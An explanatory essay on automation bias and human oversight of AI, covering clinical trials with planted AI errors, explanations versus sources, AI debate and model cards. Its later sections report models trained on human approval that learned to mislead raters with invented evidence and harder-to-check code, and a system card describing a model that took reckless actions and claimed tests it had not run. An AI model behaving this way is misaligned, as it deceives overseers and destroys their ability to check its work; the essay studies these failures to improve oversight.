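A warning that an AI may be wrong should help a physician much more than a patient who can only compare a dose with the leaflet in the box. The physician can also examine the patient, order a scan or ask a colleague, but these checks help only if she uses them. Even skilled people tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves, which researchers call automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, reports that when software wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from electrocardiograms, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

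### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. At least three processes contribute to these errors.

When automation monitors something for people, they shift their attention to other tasks. A pilot with an automatic engine monitor, for example, looks at the engines less and at the radio more. This shift is partly the purpose of automation, and it does no harm until the monitor fails.

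An AI's answer also becomes an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough from. A physician who sees an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia before examining a patient may look mainly for signs of it. Clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Finally, responsibility feels shared. A pharmacist may assume the software would have caught a dangerous drug combination, while the software's maker assumes the pharmacist will check.

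Knowing that the machine makes mistakes doesn't directly stop any of these processes. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier showed this with simulated cockpits in the 1990s. In one experiment, students tracked a target while watching gauges, and some had an automated aid that alerted them to problems. The researchers told those students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, they missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. They also followed many false alerts that the gauges contradicted. Professional pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator.

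Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But training may still reduce it. In one of the cockpit experiments, training people specifically about automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission. The difference makes sense, because people can check a wrong alert, but they get no prompt to check anything when the aid misses a problem.

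### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Lahore, Pakistan, that tested whether a modern course in AI would protect physicians from AI errors. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

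Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case and their usual reference sources, but didn't have to. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were subtle, but the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to spot them, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences.

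Three reviewers, who didn't know which advice a physician had received, scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. They looked at the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
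| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Physicians in both groups of the trial had ChatGPT's advice, but one group's advice contained planted errors. The 14-point fall therefore measures the effect of those errors. It can't show whether physicians with a faulty AI do worse than physicians with none. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's notice of a talk on this research, mistakenly describes the fall as "relative to unassisted physicians".

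The 14-point average fall probably understates the damage where the advice was wrong. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the fall on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and its advice could not have misled the rest. Among physicians who did consult it, the fall on the flawed cases may have been nearer 40 points ($14 \times 2 / 0.7 = 40$). This is a rough estimate, but the effect is large for people who had just spent 20 hours learning to be careful.

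The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse with the same advice. An earlier trial has the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* explains that all 60 physicians in that trial had been trained. The researchers varied whether the physicians could use a language model, so the 27.5-point gain in diagnostic accuracy, which KAUST's notice attributes to AI training, came from having the model. The gain may or may not have depended on the training.

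In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before using a chatbot to work through a diagnosis. The chatbot made them more accurate overall, but they too did not reliably recognize when it was helping or misleading them. Again, there is no way to tell how much the lecture helped.

### Training people to use a tool

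Training people to get more out of an AI may do little to help them catch its errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants business tasks to do with or without GPT-4, then a leading model. They designed one task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The consultants had to write a memo recommending a course of action to a company, and the right answer required combining financial data with interview comments.

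On this task, consultants who had only GPT-4 were 13 percentage points less likely to make a correct recommendation than those who worked without it, and those who also got an overview of how to use it were 24 points less likely, according to MIT Sloan. Dell'Acqua's explanation was that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI.

The extra training clearly didn't protect people from the AI's errors. It may have made them do worse, though the 11-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. If the training did hurt, one plausible reason is that the overview taught people to write better prompts, which may have led them to think good prompting had taken care of the errors. Current models may well get this task right, but the same problem can arise with any task just beyond what a tool does well.

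An employer buying a course can look at the exercises to check whether it teaches people to catch AI errors. If the AI ends up giving a good answer in every exercise, the course teaches people how to use the AI, and may also teach them that it is usually right.

### A rating for each case

A second trial from Lahore tested whether information supplied alongside the advice would help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from June 2026, reports on 72 physicians with AI training who judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

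Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two things whenever they opened one:

- ChatGPT's general accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case.
- A rating of this particular recommendation, shown as a number and as a red, orange or green light. The number was an average of ratings by three AI models from different companies.

The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

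Comparing this result with the 14-point fall in the 2025 trial can't show whether the ratings undid about half of the harm, because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. Everyone in the 2026 trial also got flawed advice, so measuring how much of the harm the ratings removed would require another group that got sound advice on all six cases.

Together, though, the trials suggest that professionals who already know that an AI makes mistakes can still benefit from learning which answers are doubtful. A physician who has taken a course knows that some of the six recommendations may be wrong, but not which ones, and checking them all thoroughly in 75 minutes is hard. A red light marking the doubtful ones helps her decide where to spend that time.

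The trial can't prove that the light caused the improvement, because no group saw the general accuracy without the ratings, or the ratings without the general accuracy. The two were also linked, because under the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the light was red when the average rating fell below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange above that level, and green only at 100%. A rating of 80% means little to someone who doesn't know whether 80% is high or low for this AI, so the ratings and the general accuracy may work best together.

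The ratings still seem likely to have caused most of the effect, because the general figure was the same on all six cases. That figure may even have been too reassuring, since models like ChatGPT do well on standard medical tests, but half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare four groups, with one shown the general figure, one the ratings, one both, and one neither. With 72 people, each group would have only 18, so the trial would have to be much bigger.

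A hospital that copied the traffic light might also benefit less from it. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one that ChatGPT makes on its own. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which had also supplied the original advice. If all three made the same mistake about a rare disease, the light could turn green for a wrong diagnosis. A hospital should therefore test such ratings on errors its own AI has made.

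### How advice shifts an expert's judgment

Years of professional experience give some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

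| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the supposed AI suggested a wrong rating, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right one, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study probably encouraged trust by making the first ten suggestions correct so that the AI would seem credible. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

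A study of pathologists shows in more detail how advice can mislead someone who never simply accepts it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a real AI system. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

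The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But it also reversed more right decisions than wrong ones. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the true value. In 38 of 560 judgments (about 7%), an expert who had been right without the AI ended up on the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a correct AI estimate turned a wrong judgment into a right one.

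The 7% figure is a share of all the judgments, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But experts don't give identical estimates two weeks apart even without advice, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the number is unknown.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as roughly a weighted average:

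$$\text{final estimate}=(1-w)\times\text{own estimate}+w\times\text{AI's estimate}$$

The weight on the AI's estimate, $w$, was about 0.44. Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%. Her final estimate is then $0.56\times20+0.44\times40=28.8\%$, which is over the 25% line. She rejected the AI's number and stayed closer to her own, but the AI still changed her decision.

The experts moved towards the AI's bad estimates as well, though less than towards its good ones. Giving advice the same weight as your own opinion is reasonable if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as you are. But someone who compromises with every piece of advice will make worse estimates whenever the advice is far from the truth.

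The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. There were 19 reversals in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. There were too few reversals to be sure of this difference.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence was also higher with the AI, rising from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. A manager who asks staff whether they are sure of a result may therefore learn only how much they agree with the AI.

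### Keeping people alert

A short course can't make a radiologist 15 years more experienced, but employers can control several other things that affect how carefully people check.

**Experience of the system's errors.** In one experiment with a simulated control system, trainees who encountered a few of an automated aid's rare failures during practice later checked its advice more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that it could fail. They still didn't check everything they should have. A hospital can use the same method by training staff on mistakes its own AI has made, mixed with correct answers and unlabelled, so that staff have to find them. Examples from an older model are less useful, because people may learn to look for errors that the current one no longer makes.

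**Accountability.** In another of Skitka and Mosier's experiments, people made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability probably weakens the feeling that the machine shares the responsibility. The benefit depends heavily on what people are accountable for. A department that reviews its radiologists on how many scans they read each day holds them accountable for speed, even if its AI policy requires careful checking.

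**Time.** The pathologists relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds per image, although a countdown isn't much like a long queue of patients. Employers often buy an AI system to save time and then expect staff to check its work. If reading a scan takes ten minutes and checking the AI's reading properly takes eight, the system saves two minutes per scan. If the schedule assumes it saves seven, staff have only three minutes to do a check that takes eight.

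Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes evidence that people monitor automation better when its reliability varies than when it is constantly high. In both Lahore trials, half of the recommendations that could mislead physicians were wrong, so the physicians had many chances to become suspicious. A good medical AI makes far fewer mistakes. If it is wrong once in 200 cases and a physician sees 40 cases a day, she will encounter an error about once a week. After months of finding nothing wrong, she may well stop looking and miss a larger share of the errors than the physicians in Lahore did. Patients could still be safer overall because there would be fewer errors to miss.

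An employer can keep people alert without making the AI less reliable by adding test cases. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images. One planted error a day would give the physician six errors to find in a five-day week instead of one. The hospital could also continuously measure how many errors its staff catch, which a survey of their attitudes cannot do.

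Planted errors have to look like real ones, or staff will learn to spot only the fakes. The hospital must tell staff that it plants errors, reveal each one as soon as the physician has responded, and make sure none can reach a patient's record. It should also plant correct but surprising recommendations. Otherwise physicians could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual, and they would reject the AI's best advice along with its mistakes.

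## Giving overseers explanations they can check

A red light beside an AI's answer can show an overseer that it needs checking, but not what is wrong with it. An explanation should help her find the faulty step. For example, an AI might say that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and explain that Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 430 million. The overseer can divide the first number by the second, get about half, and see the error without doing any research.

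Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed people this explanation and two others that also contradicted themselves. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so agreement may have been lower because those three questions were easier.

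A fluent explanation seems to make an answer feel complete. People wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came with no support, but only 28% of those that came with an explanation. An explanation also has to be true to be useful, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats persuasiveness and faithfulness to the model as separate qualities.

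### Explanations that raise acceptance

Early studies seemed to show that explanations helped, because people made better decisions when an AI gave its reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people correctly judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With an AI that good, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, even a bad explanation. The studies therefore couldn't show whether explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

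Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighting on the most influential words in a review or a short argument an expert had written for an LSAT question.

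On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI scored 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence score, and 88% when they also saw its explanation. People and the AI corrected some of each other's mistakes, but the explanations added no detectable benefit. They generally made people accept the AI's recommendation more often whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

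The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes. Participants also found out after every review whether they had been right, which few overseers do.

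### Checking has to be cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who skip a check are often making a choice about effort. Checking an explanation of a reading question takes about as much work as answering the question, so the explanation saves the reader nothing. In its simplest form, their account says that a person checks when the expected loss from an unnoticed error exceeds the verification cost:

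$$p \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the loss if nobody notices, and $c$ is the cost of checking. If a check finds only some errors, the left side has to be multiplied by the share it finds.

Suppose a clerk oversees an AI that approves invoices. One invoice in 20 is wrong, and paying a wrong one costs £200, so the expected loss is £10 per invoice. Comparing an invoice with the contract takes half an hour, or £15 of her time, which is more than the £10 it saves on average. If the AI shows her the clause that sets the price, the comparison takes five minutes and costs £2.50, so she should check every invoice.

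Now suppose the AI also writes a confident paragraph about why the invoice is correct, and after reading it she thinks only one invoice in 100 is wrong. The expected loss now seems to be £2, and even the five-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. An explanation that makes checking quicker can also make it seem unnecessary, which can cancel the benefit.

If the clerk's employer bears the £200 loss instead of her, she may also skip checks that the employer would pay for. As the AI improves, fewer checks are worth making. At one error in 200, the expected loss is £1, so even the five-minute check isn't worth making unless some errors are far more expensive than others.

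Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, people had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever it was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve but still fairly easy to check by following a line. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") did no better than the suggestion alone, because people had to trace it themselves. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

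One version coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true rate may be above zero. A more serious limitation is that a program that can detect where the route crosses a wall could reject the wrong answer without asking anyone. Overseers are most needed where no program can do this. Mazes also make explanations in general look more useful than they are, because every wrong route had a visible flaw. A wrong diagnosis, however, can come with an explanation in which every sentence is true but the decisive symptom is missing.

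### Explanations compared with sources

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 Americans each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
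| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only an answer, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones.

Averaged over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, people answered 44.5% of questions correctly with the AI's answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. Explanations might therefore suit someone who only wants more correct answers. But an overseer needs to catch the AI's wrong answers, and explanations made people slightly worse at that.

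Sources helped even though people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and some chatbots provide worse ones.

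*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with source passages as aids for checking claims. Eighty people judged claims that other people had written to be misleading. Some got ten passages from Wikipedia, some got a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, and some got both. Another group got two ChatGPT explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. The table shows how often people judged the claim correctly when ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict and when it gave the wrong one.

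| Help | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with an explanation (74%) and with passages (73%), and the explanation took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people with no help. Giving people both the explanation and the passages took as long as giving them the passages alone, and did not significantly improve accuracy when the explanation was wrong, though with 16 people per group the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

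That version of ChatGPT reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims, and current models would do much better. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. People using explanations would then be faster and more accurate on average, but they would still accept about two-thirds of the model's mistakes.

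When people did see through a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Massachusetts and was buried in a New York City cemetery.

A newer experiment suggests that people will look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, two documents that the AI had used were one click away in the same window. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Checking evidence this way takes much less effort than following a link to another site and searching the page.

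Explanations still reduced this checking. Among people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Yet people used wrong verdicts about equally often with and without explanations, 32% to 39% of the time. Perhaps people learned enough from the explanation to need only one of the documents. The experiment also made caution unusually easy, because participants who distrusted a verdict could choose "do more research" without having to do the research.

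### Results from hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

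Who was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments that all used the same design, people alone correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers will find this hardest to judge with systems that outperform them.

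The same team now keeps a running update, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on generative AI and shows the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

This time, studies in which the AI gave explanations found larger gains over people working alone. This is some of the best evidence for explanations, but those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn against reading it as cause and effect. Bansal's objection also applies. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation can raise her score just by making her agree with the AI more often.

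### Models trained on their overseers' approval

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, relies partly on human judgment to train models. Training on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, can encourage flattery. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, this training also rewards models for seeming correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and raters had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it to test it.

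Training the models raised raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. In one version of the reading task, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. The share of incorrect programs that raters accepted rose by 18 points.

The trained models had become harder to check. The first model invented or cherry-picked evidence and built arguments that were false but consistent. The second wrote programs that were less readable and contained fewer of the common errors people look for, and its faulty programs could pass every test the raters thought of. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Si and colleagues, contradictions had helped people catch wrong explanations, so an overseer may lose her best clue when developers train a model on approval.

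Raters with more time would presumably have caught more. Wen and colleagues also trained the programming model by rewarding it for passing two very simple tests, rather than directly on human ratings, though the tests agreed fairly well with the raters' verdicts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar problem. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased every kind of misleading language the researchers measured, including paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

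### Debate between AI systems

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is an attempt to make checking quick again. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know less than either of them decides who is right. Suppose one system gives a 40-step argument with a mistake in step 23. At two minutes per step, the judge would need 80 minutes to check the whole argument. The other system wins by pointing to step 23, so she needs to check only that step.

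This works only if the judge can settle the disputed step. The paired explanations that Si and colleagues tested were much like a one-round debate. One of the claims was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. ChatGPT's case for the claim put him third, and its case against put him fifth. He is fifth, but a reader who couldn't look this up could only guess which number was made up. About 42% of the reasons that people shown paired explanations gave for their decisions were about which side was more convincing. Paired explanations protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes much better than a single explanation did, but no better than the Wikipedia passages.

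Recent experiments with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI. Those with mainstream beliefs improved most, by 15.2%, though sceptics presumably had more mistaken beliefs to correct. AI judges prompted to take on similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. This weakens the case for using human judges.

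An experiment from October 2026 strengthens that case again. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human judges with weaker AI models on ten scientific and technological discoveries, and only the humans corrected their judgments. The researchers accounted for what the judges believed before the debate, so that a judge who already knew the answer would not seem to have learned it. Ten discoveries are too few to settle the matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that weak judges benefited from debate when researchers used their verdicts to train a stronger model, so the result for AI judges may depend on the task.

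Debate may also become less effective as the debaters improve. The same paper describes a 2025 study of four games in which a weaker system oversaw a stronger one. Of the four, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in ability, but the chance fell in every game as the gap widened. And people don't always make good use of arguments for both sides. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants had to consider an AI's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it freely. Overall, the paper concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people who know that an AI is usually right.

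### Designing an explanation around the check

A designer can work out how a careful overseer would test the answer, then give her what she needs to do it, such as the contract clause behind an invoice or the sentence in a patient's notes behind each claim in a summary. This material should be in the same window as the answer, since most people opened it when it was there and few followed links.

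A designer can test an explanation by timing some people as they do the task from scratch and others as they use the explanation to check the AI's answer. If checking is hardly faster, the explanation probably won't reduce overreliance, however much people like it. An explanation that sounds reasonable but doesn't make checking faster is better left out, because it may only persuade the overseer that she doesn't need to check.

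Explanations should also make errors hard to miss. The AI that was wrong about Brazil gave both population figures but left the reader to do the division. If it had to write "213 million out of 430 million is 50%" directly under "more than two-thirds", probably far fewer people would accept the answer. Software can check sums and quotations before the overseer sees them, which leaves her more time for questions that need judgment.

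Some answers take as long to check as to produce, even when the AI explains them. To check an AI's verdict on the tone of a customer review, for example, an overseer has to read the review herself. Rather than read every review, she could pick one in 20 at random, judge its tone before seeing the AI's verdict, and count how often the two differ.

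## Writing model cards for readers who can act

Before an overseer checks an AI's first answer, someone else has chosen the AI, assigned its work and decided how much time she has for checking. A model card can inform those decisions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the format partly because companies had sold face recognition systems that worked much worse for some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Buyers had no document that could have warned them, and people discovered the errors only after the systems were in use.

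Mitchell and colleagues wanted one or two pages with nine sections:

- **Model details**, such as who made the model and which version it is.
- **Intended use**, including uses the model is not suitable for.
- **Factors** that may affect performance, such as skin type or lighting.
- **Metrics**, meaning how the developer measured performance and why.
- **Evaluation data**, used to test the model.
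- **Training data**, used to build it.
- **Quantitative analyses**, with results for each group and combination of groups.
- **Ethical considerations.**
- **Caveats and recommendations.**

Separate results for each group matter because an average can hide a serious failure. If a model is right about 98% of 900 lighter-skinned faces and 70% of 100 darker-skinned ones, its overall accuracy is still 95.2%. The list of unsuitable uses follows the example of warning labels on food and toys. One suggested entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are words or pieces of words).

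Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for many readers, from software developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions, and a two-page card can hardly serve them all.

### Known failures in a 319-page card

System cards have grown far beyond two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, came out in June and is 319 pages long, which would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* is a review by someone who reads these documents whenever a major model comes out, and even that reviewer skipped parts of this one.

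The card describes failures at several levels of detail. According to the summary, the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" while pursuing a user's goals. A manager deciding whether to let the model work on her company's servers learns from this that there is a danger, but not what to look for. A later section has specific cases, with headings such as "Claude says it tested work end to end, when it had not". After reading that, she knows to ask for the test results instead of taking the model's word.

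One of the most useful statements is in the section on chemical weapons. Expert testers found that the model presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them or made them up. The only way to tell was to redo the calculation. A chemist at a paint company could use this information but would be unlikely to look for it there. The testers used an earlier version without the usual safeguards, so the released model may behave somewhat differently.

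Other statements are too general to act on. On page 12, Anthropic writes that "Output quality varies by language", but doesn't name any languages. The test results for different languages start on page 300.

### What developers leave out

Most models come from much smaller developers, who write much shorter cards or none. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of its 74,970 models had cards, and those with cards accounted for about 90% of all downloads.

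The average card had only 191 words. About 74% of cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Only about a quarter of the limitations sections discussed the limits of the model itself rather than its data, so fewer than one card in 20 had a section explaining what its model did badly. The software that sorted the text by topic may have missed some of these sections. Limitations sections were more common among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, at 39%.

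These figures are four years old. The newest broad survey of the big companies, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public about their main models and how they build, test and distribute them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, partly because the team changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. The team also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which both got the lowest score, 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that neither shares any information about its models' risks. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did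 not.

Companies publish plenty of test scores, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This is the most worrying result for a buyer, because a model trained on the test questions will do better on the test than at work.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers demand documentation that consumers don't. But scores also depend on how much effort companies put into answering the Index team's questions. A high score doesn't show that a model is safe or suits a particular job.

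### Who reads the cards

No published study appears to have measured how many people open model cards, which parts they read or what they do afterwards. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a user study, but the participants had backgrounds relevant to machine learning and documentation, so it can't show what ordinary users do. Hugging Face could find out by counting visits to cards and asking a sample of visitors what decision they were trying to make.

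An experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether model cards change behaviour. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models.

For 16 of the models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. For the other 26, which got their cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest, unconvincingly, that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect on these 26. The holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the comparison group too. The experiment leaves it unclear whether cards increase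 downloads.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how well a model card protects people, because a good card should deter some people from using the model. If a clinic reads that nobody has tested a model on children and chooses another, the card has worked as intended, even though the model has one fewer download.

### Protecting people who never open the card

A model card can protect a product's users even if they never see the card or can't act on it, as long as it changes what someone else does. For example, an engineer at a company building a counselling app could read in her summary of the card that the new Claude model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own app, claude.ai. Those instructions don't carry over to other companies' apps, so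 the engineer knows she must write and test her own. Her work could protect thousands of users, few of whom would read a system card during a crisis.

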